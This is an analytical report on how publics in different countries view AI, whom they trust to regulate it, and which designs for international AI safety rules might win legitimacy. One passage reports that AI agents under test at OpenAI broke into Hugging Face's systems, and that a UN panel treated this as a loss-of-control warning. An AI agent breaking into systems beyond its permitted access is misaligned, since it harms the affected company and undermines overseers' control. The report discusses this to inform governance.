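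The media people follow are a more promising explanation. Australians, Americans, Britons and Canadians can follow the same English-language newspapers, films and online debates about AI, which may spread the same fears. Indians, Nigerians and Singaporeans also have access to much of this material but don't show the same overall worry, so language alone can't explain the difference. Researchers could compare English-speaking and French-speaking Canadians, who live under the same national government but follow different media.

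### South Korea

South Korea shows why none of these causes is enough to explain the differences between countries. Australia is a useful comparison because the same share of people in both countries expected job losses in 2026.

| Pew's results | Australia | South Korea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mainly concerned about AI, 2025 | 49% | 16% |
| Equally concerned and excited, 2025 | 38% | 61% |
| Had heard or read a lot about AI, 2025 | 44% | 21% |
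| Trusted their own country to regulate AI, 2025 | 65% | 55% |
| Expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, 2026 | 76% | 76% |

Australia and South Korea are both rich, so income can explain why they agree about jobs but not why their overall concern about AI differs so much. South Koreans had heard less about AI than people in any other high-income country, which would fit their low concern but makes their pessimism about jobs surprising. Trust in government would be expected to reduce concern, but Australians trusted their government more than South Koreans did and were still far more concerned.

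The two South Korean results, 76% expecting job losses and 16% mainly concerned about AI, are compatible. If Pew had asked the same people both questions, at least 60% (76 − 16) would have expected job losses without being mainly concerned. Nearly all of them could have been in the large middle group, believing that AI's benefits roughly balanced the threat to jobs. A preference for middle answers may have enlarged that group.

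South Koreans' fear for their jobs seems to be real. S&P Global separately found that two thirds of South Korean internet users thought AI might replace their own jobs, though their fear was less intense than that of young Indians. The fall in youth employment in South Korean industries exposed to AI may have added to South Koreans' fear.

Age may explain part of South Koreans' calm in 2025. South Korea was the only high-income country where Pew found no significant difference in concern between older and younger adults. In the other high-income countries, people aged 50 and over were the most worried. Only 6% of South Koreans in that age group had heard a lot about AI, compared with 52% of those under 35, so many older South Koreans may not yet have formed the worries common among older people elsewhere.

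South Koreans' calm may also have been temporary. In 2025, 22% of them were mainly excited about AI and 16% were mainly concerned. By the spring of 2026, TechSpot reports, Israel was the only country in Pew's survey where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. Sampling error aside, the balance of opinion in South Korea must therefore have moved about six points or more towards concern. If it keeps moving as more people hear about AI, part of the gap with Australia will turn out to have existed because South Koreans became concerned later.

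## Whom publics trust to make the rules

In 2025, Pew found that most people trusted their own country and the European Union (EU) to regulate AI, while fewer trusted the United States and fewer still trusted China. A year later, people in a group of middle-income countries put China first. The two results come from different sets of countries, so they do not show a reversal. In both years, people tended to trust the powers they already liked.

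### Trust in 25 countries

Pew's 2025 survey asked people how much they trusted the United States, China, the EU and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". They could answer a lot, some, not too much, none at all or not sure (Pew Research Center, *Topline questionnaire*, 2025). Poushter and colleagues report that a median of 55% had at least some trust in their own country, 53% in the EU, 37% in the United States and 27% in China. A median of 60% distrusted China and 48% distrusted the United States.

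| Trust to regulate AI, 2025 (% with a lot or some) | Own country | EU | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **High-income** | | | | |
| Israel | 72 | 54 | 70 | 22 |
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| Netherlands | 68 | 68 | 35 | 25 |
| Australia | 65 | 59 | 30 | 15 |
| Canada | 64 | 57 | 33 | 17 |
| United Kingdom | 57 | 56 | 37 | 24 |
| Hungary | 56 | 56 | 56 | 43 |
| South Korea | 55 | 53 | 58 | 21 |
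| Spain | 55 | 61 | 34 | 31 |
| Sweden | 55 | 54 | 25 | 15 |
| Poland | 53 | 44 | 37 | 13 |
| France | 47 | 47 | 21 | 17 |
| United States | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Japan | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 |
| Italy | 37 | 42 | 32 | 33 |
| Greece | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| **Middle-income** | | | | |
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 58 | 54 | 64 |
| South Africa | 64 | 42 | 50 | 57 |
| Turkey | 60 | 36 | 23 | 32 |
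| Kenya | 54 | 58 | 62 | 61 |
| Mexico | 50 | 35 | 24 | 38 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| Brazil | 36 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| Argentina | 33 | 31 | 35 | 39 |

The medians do not show that some publics trusted outside regulators more than their own country. In Nigeria, 79% trusted the United States and 79% trusted China, but only 46% trusted Nigeria. Greeks trusted all three outside regulators, including China, more than they trusted Greece.

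Low trust can also reflect uncertainty rather than distrust. Fewer Argentines (31%) than Greeks (38%) trusted the EU, but fewer Argentines also distrusted it (35%, compared with 58% of Greeks), and 34% of Argentines were not sure. Many Argentines probably have no opinion of a regulator on another continent.

Pew's question doesn't specify whose AI would be regulated. A Kenyan who trusts China to regulate AI may mean that China regulates its own companies well, or that she would accept Chinese rules for AI sold in Kenya. Pew didn't ask people whom they wanted to make the rules, so high trust in a foreign power doesn't show that they want it to make theirs.

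### Why the 2026 result is not a trend

The News International reports that in Pew's 2026 survey, a median of 43% of people across seven middle-income countries trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. People in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China more than the United States or the EU. The article doesn't name the seven countries.

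*China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, says the comparison covers 12 countries and regions. Pew added 12 places to its survey in 2026, including all those named by The News International. Pew may therefore have asked the question only where it hadn't asked it in 2025. The two accounts don't match perfectly, though, because at least eight of the 12 additions are middle-income countries, not seven.

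The 2025 and 2026 medians for trust in China are not directly comparable, because the 2025 median mostly reflects rich countries, where people trust China least. The rise from 27% to 43% therefore does not mean that trust grew by 16 points in a year. Splitting the 2025 results by income shows how much the mix of countries matters.

| Median trust to regulate AI (%) | United States | China | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
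| 2025, all 25 countries | 37 | 27 | 53 |
| 2025, the 16 high-income countries | 36 | 21.5 | 54 |
| 2025, the nine middle-income countries | 50 | 39 | 42 |
| 2026, seven middle-income countries | 35 | 43 | 34 |

Trust in China was already at 39% in the middle-income countries in 2025, so most of the apparent jump disappears. The apparent fall in trust in the EU shrinks from 19 points to eight. For the United States, the two headline medians are nearly the same, at 37% and 35%, but the comparison among middle-income countries shows a gap of 15 points.

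Even that comparison doesn't establish a trend, because it compares Pakistan and Malaysia with India and Nigeria, not the same countries over time. Pew didn't survey Pakistanis in 2025, and they may have trusted China just as much then.

Comparing regulators within one country and year is much safer than comparing countries, because the same people rated all the regulators. It's reasonable to say that, of the regulators they rated, Malaysians trusted China most in 2026 and the Japanese trusted it least in 2025. Comparing trust levels in Japan and Kenya is riskier, because Pew interviewed the Japanese by telephone and Kenyans face to face.

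### Liking a country and trusting it to regulate

In nearly every country, people who view the EU, the U.S. or China favorably are more likely to trust it to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* gives examples from 2025.

| Trust the power to regulate AI | Among people who view it favourably | Among people who view it unfavourably |
| --- | --- | --- |
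| Turks on the United States | 57% | 12% |
| Turks on China | 55% | 21% |
| Poles on the EU | 61% | 17% |

These differences are large enough for trust to move when nothing about AI has changed. Overall, 23% of Turks trusted the United States to regulate AI. If *f* is the share of Turks who like the United States, and everyone else dislikes it, then

57*f* + 12(1 − *f*) = 23, so *f* ≈ 0.24.

Suppose a trade dispute lowered this share by ten points, to 14%, while people in each group answered as before. Trust in American AI regulation would fall by 4.5 points, to about 18%, even though American AI rules had not changed.

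The same pattern appears between countries. In spring 2026, Pew Research Center asked people in 36 countries for their opinion of the United States and China. Across the 24 countries also in the 2025 survey, the share who liked China correlated at about 0.86 with the share who had trusted it to regulate AI in 2025. For the United States, the correlation was about 0.76.

Some of this could come from publics that rate everyone highly. Nigerians and Kenyans, for example, both liked and trusted both powers. Subtracting one power's figure from the other's removes that habit:

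- lead in liking = share who like China − share who like the United States
- lead in trust = share who trust China on AI − share who trust the United States on AI

The correlation between the China–United States gap in liking and the gap in trust is even stronger, at about 0.90. In Israel, China trailed the United States by 62 points in liking and 48 points in trust. In Indonesia, China led by 43 points in liking and ten points in trust. Pew asked the two questions a year apart, and the correlation might have been higher if it had asked them at the same time.

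People's opinions of China and the United States also help to explain the 2026 result. In Pakistan, 90% of people had a favourable opinion of China and 15% of the United States, and in Malaysia the figures were 75% and 19%. All the places where people trusted China most on AI were among the eight where its lead over the United States in favourable opinion was largest. According to The News International, Moira Fagan of Pew said that opinions of China had improved in many middle-income countries over the past year, and that this probably contributed to trust in it as a regulator.

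Pew Research Center has asked people in the same 20 countries every year since 2023 whether they like the United States and China, but there is no comparable trend for trust in regulators. Between 2025 and 2026, the median share who liked the United States fell from 48% to 36%, and the share who liked China rose from 38% to 46%. If trust on AI moved with liking, China has probably overtaken the United States on trust in many of those countries too. Pew could find out by repeating its 2025 trust question there.

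### What the answers say about competence

Judging how competently a government would regulate AI requires some knowledge of AI and of what that government does with it. Many of Pew's respondents lacked that knowledge. In India, 46% of people had heard or read at least a little about AI, but 71% had a lot of trust in India to regulate it, so at least 25% (71 − 46) put a lot of trust in their country to regulate a technology they hadn't reported hearing of. In Kenya, 49% had heard nothing about AI, but only about 20% gave no opinion of the United States as a regulator, so at least 29% rated the United States after first hearing of AI in the interview.

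Party politics shapes the answers too. When Pew asked Americans in March 2025, early in Donald Trump's second term, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States, compared with 15% of those on the left. In Germany, 43% of people who liked the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of everyone else. Within each country, these groups live under the same rules and can read the same news about AI, so they probably disagree more about Trump or the EU than about anyone's skill at regulating AI.

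People also seem to distinguish between being good at AI and being trustworthy with it. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the Public First poll of 15 countries, most people thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability, but China still trailed on trust.

The answers still have some value, because people may like or dislike a government for reasons that are relevant to how well it would regulate AI, such as whether it is honest, keeps its promises and cares about foreigners.

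Across 17 middle-income countries surveyed by Pew Research Center, a median of 57% said China gives a great deal or a fair amount of consideration to the interests of countries like theirs when making international decisions, and 42% said the same of the United States. In South Africa the figures were 64% and 42%, and South Africans also trusted China somewhat more than the United States on AI. Their trust may reflect how they think each power treats smaller countries, which is reasonable to consider in a regulator even if it isn't knowledge of AI policy.

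### Whether people want rules at all

In the 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 70% of respondents thought AI needed regulation, and only 43% thought existing laws were adequate. The study also found clear demand for international rules and for companies to work with governments.

Survey respondents can agree that rules are needed without having to accept a slower service, a higher price or a factory that opens in another country instead. Support for regulation fell when Gallego and Kuo presented people in six countries with arguments about such drawbacks. The preference for international rules was also modest in Lundgren and Tallberg's choice experiment, where making a proposal international rather than national raised its chance of being chosen by about three percentage points.

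*Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) concludes from a nine-country survey that publics want rules for AI rather than bans. The same survey suggests that this demand doesn't come from settled opinions. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% of people gave neutral answers about AI's merits or didn't know. People who haven't decided whether AI is good or bad can easily support rules, because rules sound sensible either way, but they may change their minds when they see a particular law.

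People can want rules for AI and still distrust those who would write them. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 67% of Americans distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies. Yet Americans slightly preferred government rules to company rules in the choice experiment. They may think a company has more to gain from writing weak rules for itself.

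### A pause, a treaty or a role for the United Nations

There is less evidence on specific international measures. Pew's 2025 list of regulators included only one international body, the EU, so respondents could not choose the United Nations or any other worldwide organisation.

The Politico poll of September 2026 found that between 45% and 51% of people in six Western countries thought AI had gone far enough. That month, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also spoke in favour of slowing development and promised to cooperate on AI safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other allies, The News International reports. Canadians and Britons would probably accept the EU as a partner. In 2025, 57% of Canadians and 56% of Britons trusted the EU to regulate AI, while only 33% and 37% trusted the United States.

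The best multi-country evidence on an AI treaty is still the 2024 experiment by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in which people chose between global agreements with different features. Every option was an agreement, so the choices show which treaty people would prefer, but not how many would rather have none.

### Whether different fears lead to different regulators

People who fear losing control over AI have a reason to want international rules, since a system that escapes control in one country could do damage in every country. Those worried about their jobs may look to their own government, which sets employment law and pays unemployment benefits. But fear of catastrophe could also make people want a strong national government that doesn't rely on rival countries keeping their promises.

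The published results link trust in regulators to people's overall mood about AI, so they don't show whether trust depends on which harms people fear. Poushter and colleagues found that in 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely than those who were mainly concerned to trust their own country to regulate it. The pattern was similar for the other regulators. In Brazil, 58% of the mainly excited trusted the United States, compared with 30% of the mainly concerned. In Mexico, the figures for trust in China were 56% and 32%.

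Worried people seem to trust every regulator less, rather than shifting their trust from one to another. Greece is the clearest case because it has figures for two regulators.

| Greeks who trust each to regulate AI, 2025 | Mainly concerned about AI | Mainly excited about AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU | 30% | 62% |
| Greece | 16% | 51% |

Trust in the EU exceeds trust in Greece by 14 points among the concerned and 11 among the excited. Pew's data don't allow the same comparison for Americans, because Pew asked one sample about trust in March and another about concern and excitement in June.

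The choice experiment comes closest to linking regulators with harms. People's preference for international over national rules was more than twice as strong for AI in warfare as for AI in the workplace or in policing. But that result concerns the area to be regulated, not what each person feared most. Pew's 2026 survey asked about both jobs and regulators, so its raw data could show whether Malaysians who expect job losses trust a different regulator from those who don't. For catastrophic harms, a pollster would have to ask the same people which harm they fear most and whether they want their own government, a foreign power, a company or an international body to deal with it.

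## What the differences mean for international AI safety rules

No pollster has yet asked people across many countries which AI harm they fear most and who they want to deal with it. Without this information, governments in 2026 appointed a scientific panel on AI at the United Nations (UN), held the first UN meeting on AI governance open to every country, and endorsed a summit declaration in New Delhi. People outside the West will have more reason to accept the results of these efforts if they address the harms those people fear.

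### Where legitimacy comes from

Legitimacy can mean that people accept a rule-maker, or that they have good reason to. Pew's figures on trust in the EU, the United States and China measure acceptance. They don't show whether that acceptance is justified, since people can trust a rule-maker that writes useless rules or distrust one that writes good ones.

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished two kinds of legitimacy. Rules have input legitimacy if they reflect what the people who live under them want, and output legitimacy if they solve those people's problems. In 2013 the American political scientist Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether decision-makers are open, explain what they do and listen to outsiders. She argued that more input can partly make up for poor results, and better results can partly make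 up for a lack of input. Good procedure can't make up for a lack of either, but secrecy or corruption can undermine both.

Suppose ten rich countries meet in private and agree on limits for the most powerful AI models, and the limits prevent a disaster. Everyone on Earth benefits, so the agreement has a good deal of output legitimacy, the kind that comes from good results. But people in the other countries had no input and can't find out why the ten chose those limits. Surveys can supply a little of the missing input by showing what people want, but they don't give those people a say in the decision.

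### Who takes part in the international bodies

| Body | Who takes part | Harms it covers | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all five UN regions | Everyday and catastrophic, but not military | Publish assessments |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies, researchers and campaign groups | Both kinds, with most agreement on access to AI and on protecting children | Discuss |
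| AI summits | Governments and companies that the host country invites | Mainly catastrophic in 2023, a much wider range in 2026 | Issue voluntary declarations |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Those that tests of advanced models can detect | Share testing methods |

The UN chose the panel's members from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries and allowed at most two of any nationality. The panel includes nominees from Nigeria, Senegal, Uganda, Pakistan, Iran and Mexico, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

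The General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and two countries abstaining, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members didn't vote. The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

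In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes an earlier disagreement about the panel. Developing countries wanted governments to have a formal link to it and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence it. Both sides had a point, since scientists who answer to governments may soften their findings, while governments may ignore scientists they can't influence. Oweke also notes that four of the 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies. At most two members can be American, so at least two of these four must be nationals of other countries, which shows that choosing experts from many countries doesn't guarantee a wide range of employers.

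In July 2026 the panel published a preliminary report on seven areas, including economic effects, human rights, child safety and security, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Its first shorter brief, in September, was about loss of control. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

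The panel is not allowed to study military AI, and governments have discussed autonomous weapons separately since 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. This division suits diplomats better than the public, because autonomous weapons were one of the two most common top concerns in the six-country survey by Gallego and colleagues. People in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment also preferred international rules most strongly for warfare.

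The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries took part, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), though the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives a figure of 2,200 people from over 100 countries. Before then, according to EJIL: Talk!, governments had mostly worked on AI rules nationally, regionally or in more exclusive forums such as the G7 and the G20.

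Harms to children got a lot of attention in Geneva. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said any future agreement must put safety first, especially children's safety, and the president of the General Assembly spoke about sexual deepfakes of women and girls (Xinhua, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026). In September the co-chairs published a summary with four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need to cooperate. The UN's outline of these areas doesn't mention loss of control.

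The second Global Dialogue on AI will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have to lead governments towards "common understandings" on priorities before a wider UN review in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The priorities are therefore still open, and evidence about what publics fear could influence them.

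International AI summits have moved their focus away from catastrophic risks. The first, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, was called a safety summit. By February 2026, when India held the "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi, safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes, alongside subjects such as skills, science and economic growth. Ninety-one parties, including the United States, China and Russia, eventually supported the New Delhi declaration, according to Sina's *《AI影响峰会宣言》签署* (2026), a Chinese article about the signing. The wider agenda and the lack of binding duties probably made the declaration easier to sign.

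The network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models, has a much narrower membership: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Together these have about 1.2 billion people, or one in seven of the world's population. Kenya is the only middle-income member, and India, China and all of Latin America are missing. The network has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In July it completed its first guidance on how to test models. Countries outside the network may end up relying on tests they did not help design.

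China is promoting its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In October 2026 its foreign ministry invited more countries to join and stressed help with building AI skills and infrastructure, according to *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) in People's Daily, a Chinese state source. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) sums up the diplomatic problem.

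### The case against putting catastrophe first

Critics of an agenda that puts catastrophic harms first can point to who wrote it. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says that countries with advanced AI industries have shaped most AI rules and that the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. Uruguay's representative made a similar complaint at the General Assembly on behalf of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, and asked for their "fair inclusion" in shaping AI governance.

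In September 2026, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, asked for greater inclusion of the Global South, while other leaders called for oversight of the most advanced models (Outlook India's *Need Greater Inclusion*, 2026). The Global South is a common name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Many people who speak for these countries also have different priorities. The ITU reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in the consultations before Geneva. In CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), analysts said that spreading the use of AI and managing its effects was a more immediate concern for India than a threat to humanity's existence. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) want Indian rules on deepfakes and cyberattacks. The *Joint statement issued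 by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), from two alliances of campaign groups, calls for an approach to AI led by the Global South and based on human rights, development and respect for the planet's limits.

Restraint may also hurt some countries more than others. If governments froze AI development, American and Chinese companies would keep the powerful models they have, while a company in Lagos or São Paulo trying to catch up would have to stop. Frimpong's review, which covers research up to 2023, describes a fear in Africa that dependence on Western technology will stifle local innovation. A freeze could make that dependence permanent. On this view, the countries that created the danger would decide how to respond to it, and the others would lose some of their future growth as a result.

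The Indian commentator Mithun MK takes the point about costs seriously but still wants a temporary pause that outsiders can verify. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, MK (2026) criticises a summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, for discussing access to AI but offering no restraint on the most advanced systems. MK also warns that a pause must not protect the lead of American and Chinese companies. The complaint is about who decides and who bears the costs, and it doesn't depend on dismissing loss of control as a Western fantasy.

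### How far the objection holds

The claim about priorities is the weakest part of the case because it equates governments' priorities with those of their people. ITU reports that most groups other than governments put safety first. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, so Westerners were probably not the only ones who put safety first. But neither source breaks down priorities by region, and "safety" may have meant protecting children from chatbots as often as keeping control of AI.

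Even where people give catastrophe a low priority, they may still want protection from it. Lundgren and Tallberg asked participants to choose between pairs of proposals and to rate each proposal from 1 to 7. On average, even the less popular features received ratings above the midpoint. Participants who preferred rules for innovation were mostly not rejecting rules for safety. Governments outside the West have also shown concern, with Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria all signing the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

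A public's low ranking of catastrophic AI harms matters once safety rules become expensive. People who mildly favour limits on powerful AI may stop supporting them at the first sign that the limits are causing job losses, and a government that signed an agreement to keep good relations with other countries may not enforce it.

Public opinion also can't show how dangerous AI is. Few people would have named a pandemic as their greatest fear in the summer of 2019, but epidemiologists could not have judged the risk from that. A harm that few people expect can still deserve a lot of attention if it is large enough. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 8.2 billion people on Earth equals 8.2 million deaths on average. That result depends on the assumed probability, however, and nobody knows the true figure. The UN panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat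 the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

Experts therefore have to judge the danger on behalf of people who can't, and until now most of those experts have come from a few rich countries. Their nationality doesn't affect whether a finding is true, but Senegal's government has better reason to accept a worrying assessment if Senegalese scientists helped write it and could have objected. This is the best argument for the UN panel, even if it reaches the same conclusions as a British or American institute.

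People in poorer countries such as Kenya have as much interest in preventing a loss of control over AI as people in California. Extinction would kill everyone, and a smaller disaster might hit poorer countries harder because they have fewer hospital beds for an epidemic and fewer specialists to repair a hacked power grid. The UN panel also warns that a local failure of AI agents could spread across borders.

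This reply also supports part of the objection. Many political theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. If an accident in a California laboratory could kill people in Nairobi, Kenyans have a claim to help decide what that laboratory may do. Taking the risk of a global catastrophe more seriously therefore makes it harder to justify leaving its prevention to a few governments.

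People outside the West can have good reasons to accept an agenda that puts catastrophic AI harms first, but only if they help make the rules and don't bear an unfair share of the burden.

### Counting countries or counting people

Anyone who wants to base the agenda on public opinion has to decide how to combine opinions from different countries. An example with three invented countries shows how much that choice can matter.

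| Invented survey | Population (millions) | Put jobs first | Put loss of control first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country A | 1,400 | 30% | 40% |
| Country B | 80 | 55% | 25% |
| Country C | 60 | 60% | 20% |
| Median across countries | | 55% | 25% |
| All people together | 1,540 | 32% | 38% |

By the median, jobs lead by 55 to 25. Counting every person equally, the shares are

jobs: (0.30 × 1,400 + 0.55 × 80 + 0.60 × 60) / 1,540 = 500 / 1,540 ≈ 32%

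loss of control: (0.40 × 1,400 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.20 × 60) / 1,540 = 592 / 1,540 ≈ 38%.

Loss of control now leads, although nobody has changed their answer.

When every person counts equally, loss of control comes first only because A is so large. It leads by ten points in A, while jobs lead by 30 points in B and 40 points in C. The leads in B and C amount to 24 million people each, so loss of control comes first only if A has more than 480 million inhabitants. One compromise between the two methods is to weight each country by the square root of its population, as the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946. By that method, jobs lead by 38 to 35.

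Counting people makes the result very sensitive to errors in the largest country. If 3.3% of people in A switched from loss of control to jobs, the two would tie. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about that size, and an online sample that misses rural people could easily be further off.

Lundgren and Tallberg find that aiming for safety raises a proposal's chance of winning by 12.5 points when each of the seven countries has about the same weight. If the countries are weighted by population instead, India and China make up almost four fifths of the total, and the effect falls to about 5 points. The preference for international rules falls from 2.9 points to about 1.2. Both preferences remain, but they are much weaker evidence of what most people in these countries want.

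Counting each person equally makes sense for describing what humanity fears, while counting each country equally makes sense for predicting whether a treaty will succeed, because each government decides for itself whether to join. Anyone who publishes a global ranking of AI harms should give both results. If the ranking changes with the method, it is a poor basis for telling the UN that "the world" wants one harm dealt with first.

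### A narrow treaty on catastrophe

International rules could cover only catastrophic harms, and MK's proposal comes close to this. Independent evaluators would work inside the leading AI companies, with access to their training systems, safety practices and incident reports. Governments would agree on capability levels that trigger more testing or a temporary halt.

A narrow treaty would be shorter and easier to verify than a broad one, and probably quicker to negotiate. Few countries have companies that build the most advanced models, so an agreement among the United States, China and a few others would cover most of the danger. Countries such as Kenya or Peru would have to do very little at first, which partly answers the complaint about costs. If the treaty worked, people everywhere would have good reason to accept it.

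The main risk is that an AI treaty that locked in the lead of today's AI powers could drive away the countries most likely to catch up, so that its limits would fail when they were most needed. A similar problem arose with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred its other members from acquiring any. India called this discriminatory, never joined, and built its own weapons.

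The treaty would also depend on China and the United States, where people in the seven-country experiment showed the least interest in international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the leading AI powers may be reluctant to give up an advantage. Both governments could still sign, but they would have little public enthusiasm behind them if complying became difficult.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa announced at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to agree on prohibitions for AI by the end of 2026. The Global Dialogue won't reach even its common understandings on priorities before 2027, so supporters of a narrow treaty will probably have to negotiate it elsewhere. That would be faster, but it would give up the UN's main advantage, which is that every country has a seat.

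### One agenda for both kinds of harm

Governments could instead deal with everyday and catastrophic harms together. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposed six results for the first two Dialogues, including a framework for evaluating the most advanced models, a declaration on AI and reliable information, and a framework on capacity and access. The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026), held in China in July, also combines the two kinds of harm. It calls for preventing misuse, protecting power grids and banks, and ensuring that AI "always remains under human control".

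An agreement that covers both catastrophic and everyday harms fits survey findings better than a narrow treaty does, because many people worry about both. It also lets governments trade support. For example, a government that cares mostly about deepfakes can support tests for loss of control in return for help with deepfakes.

But a broad agenda can become so vague that every country can sign it. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes how including every country gives the UN its legitimacy but also makes it harder to agree on anything of substance. Countries also differ on whether to mention human rights. EJIL: Talk! notes that the Geneva statements by the EU, Australia and Uruguay did, while those by the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye and Japan didn't. A compromise between Washington and Beijing wouldn't settle this,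 because the division isn't simply between Western countries and everyone else.

Large packages can also fail because of a single item. Suppose governments have an independent 80% chance of agreeing on each of six items. If they must accept all six or nothing, the chance of success is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. They would do better to negotiate the items together but adopt each when it is ready. But rules on loss of control might then be adopted last, since they require the most from the most powerful countries, and the trades that made a broad agenda attractive would be harder to enforce.

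### Safety duties joined to shared benefits

A third design would cover both safety and access in one agreement. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the American lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed that a group of countries regulate their own advanced AI, share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep outsiders from undercutting these commitments.

Governments have made such bargains before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Richer countries later paid into a fund that covered poorer countries' extra costs, and every UN member eventually joined the protocol. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also promised its members help with peaceful nuclear energy, but India still didn't join.

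This design would combine capacity-building, which governments put first in the UN consultations, with safety, which most other groups put first. EJIL: Talk! describes universal access to AI as the only recurring theme in Geneva that could lead to actual commitments. If so, access may be the strongest offer supporters of safety rules can make in return.

Offering countries access to powerful AI models as a benefit can be dangerous, because a model might help someone start an epidemic. Money for phasing out a refrigerant doesn't carry that risk. Sharing medical and farming tools, training for local evaluators, and tests in local languages would be safer than handing over the most capable models. Some governments would see this as a second-class offer, perhaps rightly.

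Countries that control the benefits could also use them to win allies. At the Geneva meeting, China's representative said that countries should be free to choose AI products without having to take sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). China would gain from that freedom because it sells such products and wants to be a partner in capacity-building. But poorer countries have their own reasons to want more than one supplier, and an international fund would protect them better than separate offers from Washington and Beijing.

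Rich countries may also break their promises. In 2009 they promised poorer ones $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, and reached that sum two years late. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by delaying poorer countries' safety duties until the help arrives. Companies that build the most advanced models should have duties from the start, since they create most of the danger.

On balance, this design offers people outside the West the best reasons to accept safety rules, because it addresses both costs and control. Whether they would accept it in practice is unknown. Researchers could test this with a choice experiment that includes shared benefits as a feature of the proposals and measures how much those benefits raise support in India, Brazil or South Africa.

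### A standing global survey or citizens' assembly

International bodies hear mainly from governments and organised groups, whose views can differ from the public's. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Most diplomats and company representatives belong to this group. A regular survey of the world's publics, or an assembly of ordinary people, could correct some of that bias.

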